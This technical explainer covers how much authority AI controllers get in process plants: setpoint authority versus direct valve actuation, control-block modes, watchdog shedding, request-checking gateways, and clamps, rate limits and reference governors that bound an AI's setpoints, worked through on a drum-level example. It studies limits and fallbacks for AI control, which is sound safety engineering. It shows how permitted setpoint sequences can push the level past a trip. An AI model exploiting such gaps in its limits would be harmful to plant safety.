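# Setpoint authority and direct actuation for AI controllers in process plants

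## How a process plant is controlled and protected

Process plants, such as refineries, chemical works and water treatment plants, make their products from materials that flow, including crude oil, gas, water and chemicals in solution. A large plant may have thousands of measurements and automatic control loops. The loops adjust valves, pumps and compressors to keep flows, levels, pressures and temperatures near the values operators have chosen. A separate safety system shuts equipment down if the ordinary controls fail.

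Companies and researchers are now adding AI systems to process plant controls. A plant's owner can limit such a system to changing setpoints, the targets that the existing controllers follow, or let it move the valves and drives directly. This choice determines what someone must prove about the AI system before switching it on, and what remains to catch its errors afterwards. This section explains why by describing how plants work without AI.

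### The feedback loop

Skogestad's (2023) review of industrial practice, *Advanced control using decomposition and simple elements*, defines control as actively using a process's inputs to counteract disturbances, so that its outputs stay close to their setpoints. For example, a controller can regulate the liquid level in a vessel by adjusting the outlet valve. A sensor measures the level. The controller subtracts the measurement from the setpoint to get the error, calculates a new valve position and sends it to the valve. The level responds, and the cycle repeats, typically every second or so. Engineers call the level the controlled variable and the valve opening the manipulated variable. The inflow, which this controller cannot change, is a disturbance.

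The usual controller is a proportional–integral (PI) controller. Its proportional part moves the valve in proportion to the error. Alone, this leaves a permanent offset, because holding the valve away from its resting position takes an error that never quite goes to zero. In the 1920s plant staff had to remove the offset by hand. The integral part does it automatically, by adding up the error over time and moving the valve until the error disappears:

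$$u(t) = u_0 + K_c\left[e(t) + \frac{1}{\tau_I}\int_0^t e(s)\,ds\right]$$

Here $u$ is the manipulated variable, $u_0$ its starting value, $e$ the error, $K_c$ the gain and $\tau_I$ the integral time. A shorter integral time removes the offset faster but makes the loop more likely to oscillate. Adding a derivative term, which responds to the error's rate of change, turns PI into PID, though according to Skogestad process control rarely uses it. Plant computers work with sampled measurements, so they replace the integral with a running sum, the form that Bloor, Ahmed and colleagues (2024) use in *Control-Informed Reinforcement Learning for Chemical Processes*.

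If the valve is fully open and the error persists, the controller's running sum of the error keeps growing, and the valve then stays open long after it should have begun to close. This well-known problem is called windup. The standard fix is to feed the valve's actual position back to the controller, which uses it to limit the sum.

Feedback control is durable because it requires little knowledge of the process. A PI loop can hold a level without a detailed model of the vessel, and it tolerates errors in the model the engineer used to tune it. It can also stabilise a process that would drift if left alone, which no precalculated sequence of valve moves can do.

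### Cascade control

Engineers often stack loops so that one controller's output becomes another's setpoint. A common case, which appears in *Optimizing Operation Recipes with Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Interpretable Control* (2025), is a chemical reactor surrounded by a jacket of fluid. The outer loop controls the reactor temperature by setting a target for the jacket temperature, and a faster inner loop holds the jacket at that target. Distillation columns, which separate liquids by boiling point, typically use three stacked loops to control composition. The composition controller sets a temperature target, the temperature controller sets a flow target, and only the flow controller moves the valve.

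The inner loop corrects disturbances that arise within it before they affect the variable the outer loop controls. It also compensates for the valve's uneven response. The same increase in opening may add a lot of flow at one position and very little at another, but the outer controller only sets a flow target, and the inner loop adjusts the valve to meet it.

All this depends on the loops running at different speeds. Skogestad measures a loop's speed by its closed-loop time constant, roughly the time it takes to cover 63% of a change in its setpoint, and recommends that the outer loop's constant be at least 4 and preferably 10 times the inner loop's. After four time constants a simple inner loop has covered 98.2% of the change, so it has practically settled before the outer controller moves again. The algebra leads to the same number. If $\tau_1$ and $\tau_2$ are the outer and inner constants,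 and both loops are approximately first-order, the behaviour of the pair follows from the roots of

$$\tau_1\tau_2 s^2 + \tau_1 s + 1 = 0,$$

which are real, meaning that the pair does not oscillate, only when $\tau_1/\tau_2 \ge 4$. At a ratio of about 3 or less the loops begin to work against each other.

Wide spacing between the time constants of nested loops makes the outer loops slow. If four loops are nested with a factor of 10 between neighbours, and the fastest is a flow loop with a time constant of 10 seconds, the slowest has a time constant of about 2.8 hours. An AI system that writes setpoints is another outer controller, so the same spacing applies to it.

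### The layers above the loops

The fast loops make up *regulatory control*. *Supervisory control* is the layer above, which determines their setpoints. Some plants also have an optimisation layer above that, which sets targets for the supervisory layer on economic grounds. *Economic Plantwide Control* (Skogestad, 2017) gives typical time scales: seconds for regulatory control, minutes for supervisory control, an hour for optimising part of a plant, a day for optimising a whole site and weeks for scheduling.

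Real-time optimisation (RTO) usually works from a detailed steady-state model of the plant. It minimises the cost of feed and energy less the value of the products, and its answer is a set of setpoints. Model predictive control (MPC) is the most ambitious form of supervisory control. At each step it uses a dynamic model to predict the plant's response over the next $N$ steps and looks for the moves that minimise a cost such as

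$$J_c = \sum_{k=0}^{N}\left[(y_k - y_{s,k})^\top Q\,(y_k - y_{s,k}) + \Delta u_k^\top R\,\Delta u_k\right],$$

subject to limits on the variables. The first term penalises predicted outputs $y$ that stray from their setpoints $y_s$; the second penalises large moves $\Delta u$; the matrices $Q$ and $R$ set the balance. The controller makes the first move, measures again and repeats the whole calculation. In the typical arrangement, as Bloor and colleagues describe it, MPC passes its results down as setpoints to PID loops. But the supervisory layer may also write some valve positions directly, so direct access to valves is older than the present interest in AI.

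Few plants have every layer of control. Industry has used model predictive control since the mid-1970s, and it became common in refining and petrochemicals at the end of the 1980s, but other process industries adopted it much more slowly than its supporters expected. Most plants have no real-time optimization layer. Manual control is still common, according to the lecture slides *Supervisory control*. In many plants, then, an AI system that chose setpoints would take over a job that an operator now does by typing numbers into a screen.

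Academic researchers have proposed replacing the layers with a single optimiser that moves the valves to minimise cost, without any setpoints, which could in theory perform better. Skogestad objects that robustness is hard to express in money, so a purely economic cost function tends to omit it, and that merging the layers gains little when they work on different time scales. He allows exceptions for batch processes, which never reach a steady state, and for simple processes, which may not need separate layers. The same considerations apply when the single controller is a neural network, with the added difficulty that nobody can tell from its equations why it makes a given move.

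### Purdue levels and the safety system

Control engineers sort calculations by what they decide, while network engineers use the Purdue model to sort equipment by where it sits. The model numbers plant systems from the field devices up to the business networks. The table follows *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), guidance that the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) wrote with eight other security agencies from seven countries. Operational technology means the computers that monitor and move physical equipment.

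| Purdue level | What it contains | AI uses in the guidance |
|---|---|---|
| 0: field devices | Sensors, valves, drives | Source of data for training models |
| 1: local controllers | Programmable controllers that regulate one process or line | Small pre-trained models that detect anomalies, balance loads or maintain a known safe state |
| 2: local supervision | Distributed control systems, operator screens | Early signs of equipment trouble, with alerts to operators |
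| 3: site-wide supervision | Databases of past measurements, production management | Maintenance forecasts, recommendations to operators |
| 4 and 5: business networks | Company IT systems | Workflow, analysis of plant and business data, including by large language models |

The distributed control system (DCS), the network of controllers and operator stations that runs most regulatory control, fits in two rows because CISA lists it at level 2 but its controllers do level 1 work. Most of the AI uses in the right-hand column involve monitoring, forecasting or making recommendations, and only the level 1 entry comes close to control.

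Safety standards call the ordinary controls the *basic process control system* (BPCS). A separate *safety instrumented system* (SIS), with its own sensors, logic and valves, brings the process to a safe state when a measurement crosses a limit. The separation matters because a fault in the ordinary controls is a common cause of danger. For example, if a level sensor sticks at a low reading, the level controller will hold the outlet valve nearly shut and let the vessel fill. The safety trip can still act if it has its own sensor, but not if it relies on the stuck one.

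An SIS does not optimise the process. It acts only on a demand, which is an occasion when it is needed. It will fail on a small fraction of demands, and its designers have to estimate that fraction. Good practice is to keep an AI system out of the SIS altogether, whatever permission it has in the BPCS. CISA says language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in these environments.

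### Three permissions for an AI system

Machine learning can in principle support or replace any controller or model in the hierarchy (Himmel, Matschek et al., 2023, *Machine Learning for Process Control of (Bio)Chemical Processes*). The plant's owner decides separately what the machine learning system may write to, and has three main options.

With *advice*, the AI system only recommends changes, and an operator decides whether to make them. With *setpoint authority*, it changes setpoints without waiting for approval, but regulatory loops still move the valves. With *direct actuation*, it sets the manipulated variable, such as a valve opening or a drive speed, without a regulatory loop in between.

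*A Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (Bloor, del Rio Chanona and colleagues, 2025) makes much the same distinction within reinforcement learning, which trains a controller by trial and error. It treats learned regulatory control separately from learned setpoint scheduling, which sits above the loops and pursues economic goals. *Safety-Gated Agentic Supervisory Control on a Coupled Distillation Benchmark* (2026) provides a recent example of setpoint authority, so far only in simulation. An AI agent proposes composition setpoints for a distillation column, a rate limiter restricts how fast they can change, and a fixed regulatory layer controls the column to those setpoints.

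The boundaries are sometimes unclear. Many of the regulatory schemes in the survey keep the PID controller and let the AI system adjust its gains, which are neither setpoints nor valve positions. Badly chosen gains can make a loop oscillate even when its setpoint is constant, so this permission is probably closer to direct actuation. An operator who accepts every recommendation has in effect given an advisory system setpoint authority, and CISA warns about this kind of overreliance. It warns more strongly about AI that directly influences control, where a problem can escalate before the operators know of it. The agencies advise owners to limit such control when no human is in the loop. They do not distinguish between an AI system that moves a setpoint and one that moves a valve, although the two can fail in very different ways.

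### What a formal guarantee consists of

A formal guarantee is a claim about every situation that a mathematical model allows, whereas testing covers only the situations tried. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) divides such a guarantee into three parts. The *world model* describes how the controller's actions affect the plant, including the disturbances and uncertainties the plant may meet. The *safety specification* states what counts as acceptable, for instance that the liquid in a vessel never rises above a given height. The *verifier* produces a checkable argument that the controller meets the specification in every case the model covers. The result may be a proof or an upper limit on the probability of a violation, and either holds only relative to the model. If the real inflow can exceed the largest inflow in the model, the vessel may overflow even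 though the proof is correct, which is why Dalrymple and colleagues ask for models that err on the side of including too much. This is hard to achieve for process plants. Himmel and colleagues point out that old operating records may no longer match the plant, because equipment fouls and ages, and that new experiments can mean stopping production.

### The worked plant

We can compare the arrangements numerically using a small imaginary plant, a drum with straight sides. Liquid flows in from an upstream unit, and a level controller sets the outflow.

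| Quantity | Symbol | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-section of the drum | $A$ | 2 m² |
| Inflow in normal operation | $q_{in}$ | 2.0 m³/min, varying by up to 0.2 either way |
| Most that the inlet valve could pass | | 3.5 m³/min |
| Outflow through the outlet valve | $u$ | 0 to 4 m³/min |
| Controller gain | $K_c$ | 1 m³/min per metre |
| Integral time | $\tau_I$ | 2 min |
| Level at which the SIS trips | | 3.0 m |
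| Level at which the drum overflows | | 4.0 m |

Inflow to the drum normally varies by up to 0.2 m³/min, and any controller has to handle that. An inflow of 3.5 m³/min would mean that something upstream had gone wrong and the inlet valve was wide open.

If the liquid's density is constant, the mass balance reduces to a balance of volumes. The level $h$, in metres, rises when more comes in than goes out:

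$$A\,\frac{dh}{dt} = q_{in} - u$$

The controller compares $h$ with its setpoint $h_s$. A high level calls for more outflow, so the error here is the level minus the setpoint, the reverse of the usual order:

$$u = u_0 + K_c\left[(h - h_s) + \frac{1}{\tau_I}\int_0^t (h - h_s)\,ds\right], \qquad 0 \le u \le 4$$

The starting value $u_0$ is 2.0 m³/min, which balances the normal inflow. For simplicity, the manipulated variable is the outflow itself, as if the valve delivered the commanded flow at once. In a real plant, a fast inner flow loop would come close to this.

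The three permissions differ in which variables in these equations the AI system can change. If it can only advise, its advice changes neither $h_s$ nor $u$ until an operator acts. Under setpoint authority it writes $h_s$, and the controller equation still determines the outflow. Under direct actuation it writes $u$, so the controller equation no longer applies and only the mass balance and the valve's limits remain.

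## How an AI command reaches a valve

An AI system usually runs on a separate computer from the controllers that run the loops. To change the drum's setpoint $h_s$ or its outflow $u$, it has to send a number over a network to the program that runs the level loop, which an engineer must have configured to use that number. That configuration also determines what the valve does if the numbers stop arriving.

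### Control blocks and their modes

In modern control systems, engineers build loops by connecting *function blocks*, which are small standard programs, on a screen. The drum needs an input block to read the level sensor, a PID block to calculate the outflow and an output block to drive the valve. Each block runs in a mode, which determines where its setpoint and output come from. The table lists the main modes for a PID block, based on Endress+Hauser's *ControlCare Application Designer*, a 2010 manual for plant controllers. Other manufacturers use the same modes with small differences.

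| Mode | Source of the setpoint | Source of the output |
|---|---|---|
| Manual | Operator | Operator |
| Automatic | Operator | PID calculation |
| Cascade | Another block | PID calculation |
| Remote cascade (RCAS) | Outside computer | PID calculation |
| Remote output (ROUT) | Not used; keeps its last value | Outside computer |

A PID block gives the outside computer setpoint authority in RCAS mode and direct actuation in ROUT mode. Both modes serve any control program that runs outside the blocks, such as a model predictive controller, and neither was designed for AI.

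Suppose the AI's target for the drum's level is 1.8 m. In RCAS mode, the AI writes 1.8 to a parameter called RCAS_IN, often through an OPC server, a standard program for exchanging data between industrial systems. The PID block takes 1.8 as its setpoint and still calculates the outflow itself. In ROUT mode, the AI writes an outflow to ROUT_IN instead, and the PID block copies that number to its output.

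Anyone checking an AI system's permission has to look at the block as well as the mode, because output blocks can also run in remote cascade (RCAS). An output block's setpoint is the valve position, so an AI system that writes it has direct actuation even though the screen shows "remote cascade".

A PID block's high and low setpoint limits also need checking. In Endress+Hauser's controllers, they normally apply only to the operator's entries, and an engineer must select an option to apply them to RCAS_IN. If nobody selected it for the drum, the AI could request a level of 3.5 m, which is above the trip.

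In DeltaV, Emerson's distributed control system, the remote modes RCAS and ROUT exist only for regulatory control, according to an answer on a user forum, *EDC Block Modes (RCAS?)*. The blocks that open and close on/off valves accept commands in ordinary cascade mode instead, without the timeout that the remote modes provide, so an engineer who lets an AI system operate these valves would have to build a timeout.

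### The handshake

An outside computer and the block complete a handshake before the computer takes over, because the valve could jump if the computer started with whatever value it held. A block has a *target mode*, the mode someone has requested, and an *actual mode*, the mode it is running in. The two can differ during the handshake.

Suppose the drum's level loop is in automatic with a setpoint of 1.5 m, and the operator changes the target mode to RCAS. The actual mode stays automatic while the AI's software reads the current setpoint from the block's RCAS_OUT parameter and starts its calculation from 1.5 m. Once the software has completed the handshake, the actual mode changes to RCAS. For direct actuation, the software would read ROUT_OUT instead and start from the present outflow of 2.0 m³/min. In both cases, starting from the current value makes the transfer to the AI bumpless.

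RCAS_OUT remains useful afterwards because it gives the outside computer the setpoint the block is using. If a limit has cut the AI's requested setpoint from 1.8 m to 1.7 m, a conventional control program can use the returned value to avoid windup. A neural network can do so only if its designers made that value one of its inputs.

### When the commands stop

Computers crash and network links fail, so a block in a remote mode runs a watchdog, a timer that restarts whenever a new command arrives. If the timer runs out, or if a command arrives marked as bad, the block drops to a local mode, which is called mode shedding. The time limit is SHED_TIME in DeltaV. Endress+Hauser has separate limits for the two permissions, SHED_RCAS and SHED_ROUT, and gives 200 milliseconds as an example. Setting the limit to zero turns shedding off.

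The limit has to suit the AI's update rate. An AI system that sends a setpoint every five minutes would never stay in RCAS with a 200-millisecond limit. An engineer might add a small program that repeats the AI's last setpoint several times a second, but the timer would then detect only that program's failure, and the AI could crash without anyone noticing. Endress+Hauser's test checks whether a new value has been received, while DeltaV's, according to the forum answer, checks whether the value has changed. If that description is literally correct, DeltaV would shed a healthy AI system that had good reason to keep its setpoint constant. This is worth testing on the actual controller before relying on it.

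An engineer chooses which mode the block enters when it sheds its remote mode. Endress+Hauser offers four options: automatic, manual, the mode the block was in before, or the next local mode that the configuration permits. Each option has two versions. With "normal return" the block goes back to the remote mode once the outside computer has repeated the handshake, and with "no return" it stays in the local mode until someone resets it. The default setting is invalid, so the engineer has to choose one.

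A block in RCAS would naturally fall back to automatic, as in Endress+Hauser's example. The PID calculation continues, and only the source of the setpoint changes. In the example, the block switches to a setpoint that the engineer has stored for safe operation, and the switch can itself cause a disturbance. If the AI had raised the drum's level to 2.5 m and the stored setpoint was 1.5 m, the error would jump by 1 m and proportional action would immediately raise the outflow from 2.0 to 3.0 m³/min. Limiting how fast the setpoint can move prevents this jump. At 0.05 m/min, the setpoint would take 20 minutes to come down.

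ROUT can also shed to a working loop, and in Endress+Hauser's example it returns to cascade. But someone has to keep that loop tuned and its setpoint sensible while the AI controls the valve. If the owner installed the AI because no PID loop could do the job, the remaining choice is manual, which leaves the valve where the last command put it until an operator moves it.

The mode the block sheds to affects whether the drum level recovers after the AI connection fails. Suppose the level is 1.5 m, inflow and outflow are both 2.0 m³/min, and the connection fails just as the inflow rises to 2.2 m³/min, the top of its normal range. If the block sheds to automatic with a setpoint of 1.5 m, the level rises by about 0.11 m over the next 2.4 minutes and then comes back down. If it sheds to manual, the outflow stays at 2.0 m³/min, the level rises by 0.1 m every minute, and the SIS trips after 15 minutes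 unless an operator steps in.

A worse case is an AI system whose last command before failing was to shut the outlet. With an inflow of 2.0 m³/min, the level rises 1 m a minute. It would rise about 3 mm before a 200-millisecond limit expired, but with a five-minute limit it would reach the trip after 90 seconds. Even the short limit helps only if the block sheds to automatic, because shedding to manual would keep the outlet shut. A five-minute limit is much less of a problem under setpoint authority, because the level loop keeps working while the timer runs.

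A watchdog detects missing commands and commands marked as bad, but not a wrong command that arrives on time. Function blocks offer some protection against wrong commands through *local override*, in which a separate signal, such as a high-level switch, forces the output to a preset value. Endress+Hauser ranks local override well above ROUT, the lowest-priority mode, so the switch can take control of the valve from the AI. Local override is still part of the ordinary control system and is not a substitute for the SIS.

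### Authority, speed and location

An AI system's authority, speed and location are separate choices. A program in a distant data centre can write to ROUT_IN as easily as to RCAS_IN if the network allows it, and if the block is in ROUT, that program has direct actuation. A small model running on a controller next to the drum might have access only to RCAS_IN, which would limit it to setpoint authority. Either could write every second or every hour.

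The AI's authority affects how fast it should act. The drum's level loop has a time constant of very roughly 2 minutes (the cross-section divided by the gain), so under Skogestad's spacing rule an AI system that writes the loop's setpoint should have a time constant of at least 8 minutes and preferably 20. With direct actuation, no loop runs beneath the AI, so it has to be fast enough to handle disturbances itself. If it set the drum's outflow every five minutes, and the inflow rose by 0.2 m³/min just after one of its moves, the level would rise by half a metre before the next move, more than four times the deviation the PI controller allows.

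Where the AI runs mainly affects delay and exposure to attack. CISA and its partner agencies warn that cloud hosting can add delay and that AI systems may miss the strict timing that plant equipment needs. This matters more when the AI takes an active part in control. Direct actuation from the cloud therefore suits only slow processes or plants with a good local fallback.

### Gateways that check requests

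A plant owner can put a gateway between the AI and the control blocks that accepts or rejects each change the AI requests. The most developed scheme comes from NAMUR, an association of companies that use automation in the process industries. Its Open Architecture leaves the existing control system intact and adds a separate domain for monitoring and optimisation software, where an AI system would normally run. Data leave the control system through a one-way link called a *data diode*. Commands can enter only through a component called *verification of request*, which NAMUR specifies in its recommendation NE 178.

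Zhao, Schoon and colleagues (2026), in *An Edge–Native Industrial Verification of Request System*, list six steps in NE 178. Pakala and Diedrich (2024), in *Modelling of NOA 178 Verification of Request concept*, explain most of them using a water tank:

1. *Authentication and authorisation.* The gateway checks who sent the request and whether that sender is allowed to make it.
2. *Verification.* It tests the request against logical conditions that the plant owner has written.
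3. *Mapping.* It translates a general request, such as "stop the water supply to the tank", into a change to a particular valve.
4. *Propagation.* It passes the request on towards the control system.
5. *Acceptance.* It checks that the plant is ready, for instance that any staff who have to be present are on site.
6. *Mapping verification.* It checks that the change is needed and possible. If a request involves several changes and one of them is impossible, the gateway rejects them all.

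The system timestamps and stores every request and reply. The gateway does the mapping, so the sender needs no knowledge of the plant's layout. Valve World Expo's *Newly published NE178 NAMUR Open Architecture Verification of Request* lists protecting that knowledge among the recommendation's purposes.

In Pakala and Diedrich's prototype, the outside program can only ask to open or close the valve that feeds the tank. The gateway rejects a request to close it if the water is already below the midpoint between the tank's minimum and maximum levels, because the supply might stay off indefinitely. This rule is sensible, but the gateway checks the level only when the request is made. A similar rule for the drum might allow the AI to shut the outlet whenever the level was below 2 m. A request at 1.5 m would pass, and the SIS would trip 90 seconds later.

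Gateways of this kind therefore suit setpoint authority better than direct actuation. A range check can limit the drum's level setpoint to, say, 1.0 to 2.0 m, and the level loop then adjusts the valve to hold the level at the setpoint. A range check on the outflow excludes almost nothing, since every value from 0 to 4 m³/min is right in some situation. To judge an outflow command, the gateway would need a process model to predict the level. It would also have to complete all six steps for every move of the valve.

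The gateway and the watchdog can also interfere with each other. If the gateway rejects a request and sends nothing in its place, the block cannot distinguish the rejection from a broken connection and may shed. The engineer has to decide whether a rejected request should cause the block to shed.

The technology is still young. Zhao and colleagues describe most existing implementations as proprietary. They criticise an earlier design that ran the checks in a commercial cloud, because it exposed the gateway to attack and spread the steps over several devices. Their version runs on a single device inside the plant, and they tried it on a modular plant in a laboratory. In its *Call for Experts*, PI, the organisation behind the PROFIBUS industrial network, seeks members for a new working group on verification of request.

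### The December 2025 guidance

The guidance that CISA and its partners published on 3 December 2025 is voluntary and covers all kinds of critical infrastructure. Its table groups AI uses by location (Purdue level), and no row describes an AI system that writes setpoints or valve positions, so an owner cannot use the table to decide how much authority to give an AI system.

The agencies prefer *push-based* designs, in which the plant sends data out to the AI and the AI has no standing connection back in. They advise limiting active control without a human in the loop, citing delay as well as safety. They also want every AI-enabled process to be able to revert to "traditional automation or manual", and they ask owners to set the level of AI performance below which it should revert. The AI should have its own identity in the logs so that investigators can tell its actions from those of an operator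 or another machine.

Function blocks already do part of this. Mode shedding reverts control to traditional automation or manual, and "no return" requires a human decision before the AI can resume. However, the guidance treats the two fallbacks as equal alternatives, although in the drum one limits the rise to 0.11 m and the other leads to a trip in 15 minutes. Shedding also does not respond to poor performance, so a separate monitor would have to compare the AI's results with the owner's thresholds and either change the block's mode or mark the AI's commands as bad.

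### Getting a command back in

If the AI is outside the plant network and data can only flow outwards, it can monitor the drum's level but cannot change $h_s$ or $u$. An operator must then read the AI's recommendation and type it in, so the system is advisory even if its designers intended it to close the loop.

The security case for accepting this is strong. An intruder could also use an inbound connection that is always open, and would gain whatever authority the AI has. An intruder who took control of the AI could change the drum's setpoint in the first arrangement and move the valve in the second. Zhao and colleagues cite two attacks on industrial control systems: the Industroyer malware attack on Ukraine's power grid in 2016, and the Triton attack on a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia.

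The case for a return path is that manual entry is slow and prone to error. Zhao and colleagues argue that automatic changes reduce downtime, operators' workload and mistakes in reconfiguring a plant by hand. An operator who has to retype a setpoint every ten minutes will probably stop examining each one, which is the overreliance that CISA warns about. According to Pakala and Diedrich, NE 178 calls for efforts to automate the acceptance step without human intervention, which is hard to reconcile with the agencies' wish for a human in the loop.

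The two positions are closer on network design than they appear. CISA objects to "persistent inbound access" but accepts *brokered* designs, in which an intermediary handles the exchange. The NSA (2025), one of the partner agencies, summarises the advice as pushing data to a separate AI system "where appropriate". A gateway that receives individual requests, checks them and passes on a few setpoints an hour seems compatible with that wording, though the owner would still have to justify running it without an operator's approval.

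Direct actuation is much harder to fit into the same scheme if the AI has to move a valve every second. The practical solution is to put the AI inside the control network, where its commands cross no boundary and travel a shorter distance. Model updates still have to come in from outside, and the owner loses the gateway's checks unless someone also installs a gateway inside the network. Without one, only the limits, overrides and shedding rules in the control blocks can check a bad command before the SIS acts.

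## Setpoint authority: what limits on setpoints can guarantee

An AI system with setpoint authority can move the drum's outlet valve only through the level controller. To prove that the level stays below the trip, an engineer must therefore analyse the drum and controller as a closed loop whose input is the setpoint. The analysis can leave out the AI system if it covers every sequence of setpoints that the plant's limits allow. The proof then holds whether the setpoints come from a neural network, a language model or an intruder. Control engineers already treat other sources of setpoints this way. *Command Governors with Inexact Optimization and without Invariance* (2021) describes a safety supervisor for setpoints from a human operator or an autonomous vehicle's planning software.

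In Dalrymple and colleagues' terms, the world model is the drum's mass balance plus the controller equation, and the specification is that the level never reaches 3.0 m. Whether the specification is guaranteed to hold then depends on the limits placed on the setpoint.

### Why a clamp is not enough

Suppose the owner clamps the setpoint to between 1.2 and 2.6 m, which keeps it at least 0.4 m below the trip. The level can still go outside this range, because the clamp limits only the setpoint.

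To raise the level, the controller has to hold the outflow below the inflow. While the level is below its setpoint, the integral part builds up a negative sum. That sum is still negative when the level reaches the setpoint, so the outflow is still too low and the level keeps rising. For the level to settle, the outflow has to return to 2.0 m³/min to match the inflow, which requires the sum to return to zero. The level must therefore stay above the setpoint long enough to cancel the error that accumulated below it. With this form of controller, no choice of gain or integral time eliminates the overshoot.

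The size of the overshoot follows from the two drum equations. Combining them and differentiating once gives

$$2\ddot h + \dot h + 0.5\,h = \dot h_s + 0.5\,h_s + \dot q_{in}.$$

This is a damped oscillator with a natural frequency of 0.5 radians per minute and a damping ratio of 0.5. If the setpoint makes a sudden step, the fraction of the step that the level has still to cover after $t$ minutes is

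$$\phi(t) = e^{-0.25t}\left[\cos(0.433t) - 0.577\sin(0.433t)\right].$$

The fraction starts at 1, reaches zero after 2.4 minutes and falls to a minimum of −0.298 after 4.8 minutes, so the level overshoots by about 30% of the step. A step from 1.2 to 2.6 m is 1.4 m high, so the level peaks at 2.6 + 0.298 × 1.4 = 3.02 m. This trips the plant after a single permitted setpoint change, even though the inflow is steady and every component is working.

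Repeated changes are worse, because the AI can time a new step to add to the swing left by the last one. The level at any moment is a weighted average of past setpoints, but some of the weights are negative. Setpoints from the last 4.8 minutes count positively, those from the 7.3 minutes before that count negatively, and so on in alternation with shrinking weights. The positive weights add up to 1.357 and the negative ones to −0.357. The highest level the AI can produce therefore comes from asking for 2.6 m wherever the weight is positive and 1.2 m wherever it is negative:

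$$1.357 \times 2.6 - 0.357 \times 1.2 = 3.10 \text{ m}.$$

This needs no elaborate plan. If the drum is settled at 2.6 m and the AI drops the setpoint to 1.2 m for 7.3 minutes before restoring it, the level peaks at 3.09 m. Variation in the inflow can add up to another 0.26 m. An optimiser that switches back and forth between two nearly equal answers could make these setpoint changes by accident.

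The owner could narrow the clamp to a range of 1.2 to 2.33 m. The worst-case level, calculated the same way and including the normal variation in inflow, then stays just below 3.0 m, but relying on the clamp alone gives up 0.27 m of working range. The owner could also switch to a common variant of the controller in which the proportional part responds to the level but not to the setpoint, which cuts the overshoot to 16%. With the original clamp, the worst case is then 2.87 m if the inflow is steady, but 3.13 m if it varies, which is still too high.

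### Adding a rate limit

A rate limit stops the AI from changing the setpoint suddenly. Suppose the setpoint moves by at most $v$ metres per minute and stays below $r_{\max}$, and the inflow stays within $D$ of 2.0 m³/min.

A slow change in setpoint is a series of many tiny steps. Each one opens a small gap between the level and the setpoint, which then closes along the curve $\phi$. The gap at any moment is the sum of what remains of all these steps. In the worst case every remainder has the same sign, and the gap is $v$ multiplied by the total area between $\phi$ and zero:

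$$\int_0^\infty |\phi(t)|\,dt = 2.61 \text{ minutes}.$$

The inflow works through the same curve. A small burst of extra liquid raises the level by its volume divided by the drum's cross-section of 2 m², and the controller removes the rise along $\phi$. Its worst-case effect is therefore 2.61$D$/2, or about 1.31$D$. Adding the two effects to the highest permitted setpoint gives

$$h \le r_{\max} + 2.61\,v + 1.31\,D.$$

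With $r_{\max}$ = 2.6 m, $v$ = 0.05 m/min and $D$ = 0.2 m³/min, the bound is 2.6 + 0.13 + 0.26 = 2.99 m, which is below the trip. The bound holds for every setpoint sequence within the two limits if the loop had settled inside the range when the AI took over.

A margin of about 1 cm is uncomfortably small, but the formula overestimates the highest level. The gap can be that large only if the setpoint is falling during the final 2.4 minutes, so the setpoint could not be at 2.6 m at the end. Using the clamp and the rate limit together in the calculation replaces 2.61$v$ with 1.52$v$ and gives a highest level of 2.94 m. Most of the rise above 2.6 m comes from inflow variation, and no limit on the AI can reduce that part.

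The rate limit also protects the equipment downstream. With the clamp alone, setpoint changes can swing the outflow by nearly 1.7 m³/min in either direction, and adding the rate limit reduces this to 0.17 m³/min. However, the limit also slows setpoint changes, so moving the setpoint from 1.2 to 2.6 m takes 28 minutes.

### Checking that the limits apply to the AI

PID blocks usually have settings for both high and low setpoint limits and rate limits. The high and low limits may apply to the AI's setpoints only if an engineer has selected that option, as in Endress+Hauser's controllers. Rate limits are harder to extend to the AI's setpoints. The *PID Control Block Parameter List* for one fieldbus device states that control blocks apply rate limits only in automatic mode. In Yokogawa's *FVX110 User Manual*, all four limits (high, low, rising and falling) apply in automatic mode, but only the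 high and low limits can be extended to cascade and remote cascade modes.

On such products, an engineer can enter a limit of 0.05 m/min in the right field, test it by typing in a new setpoint, and see the level rise gently, yet the AI can still make a step of 1.4 m. By contrast, *SV variation rate & high/low limiter*, from another maker's manual, describes a rate limit that also works in cascade, and Rockwell Automation's *Process Proportional + Integral + Derivative (PPID)* lists a setpoint clamp with separate limits for upward and downward changes. The safe course is to test the limits by sending steps from the AI's own connection. If a block does not limit remote setpoints, an engineer can put a separate limiter ahead of it. It must run inside the control system, because a limit in the AI's own software may fail along with the AI.

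### The reference governor

The rate limit slows every change equally, including a move from 1.4 to 1.5 m that could not cause a trip. A *reference governor* slows only the changes that would otherwise be unsafe. It is a small program between the AI and the level controller that predicts how the loop would respond to a requested setpoint and passes on as much of the change as is safe. *Reference and Command Governors for Systems with Constraints* (Garone, Di Cairano and Kolmanovsky, 2016) surveys the theory and many variants.

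The governor relies on a set of safe pairs, called the *maximal output admissible set*. Each pair consists of a setpoint and a current state of the loop, which for the drum is the level and the controller's running sum. A pair belongs to the set if the level would stay within its limits forever with the setpoint held constant.

At each time step $k$, the governor goes through four steps:

1. It reads the state of the loop and the AI's request, $r(k)$.
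2. It checks whether the request and the state form a safe pair. If they do, it passes on the request unchanged.
3. If they do not, it looks for the largest fraction $\kappa$ of the change that gives a safe pair.
4. It sends the controller the setpoint

$$h_s(k) = h_s(k-1) + \kappa\,[r(k) - h_s(k-1)], \qquad 0 \le \kappa \le 1.$$

If the AI asks for something dangerous, $\kappa$ may be zero, which leaves the setpoint where it was. This is always safe because the previous setpoint was safe to hold forever from the previous state, and one time step later the loop is further along the same predicted path. The set is therefore invariant, meaning that a loop that starts inside it stays inside. The guarantee depends only on this argument, so it holds however the AI chooses $r$. *Less Conservative Robust Reference Governors and Their Applications* (2024) states formally that the limits hold at all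 times if the first setpoint and the estimated state form a safe pair. An owner should therefore not hand the setpoint to the AI during an upset, when the starting pair may be outside the set.

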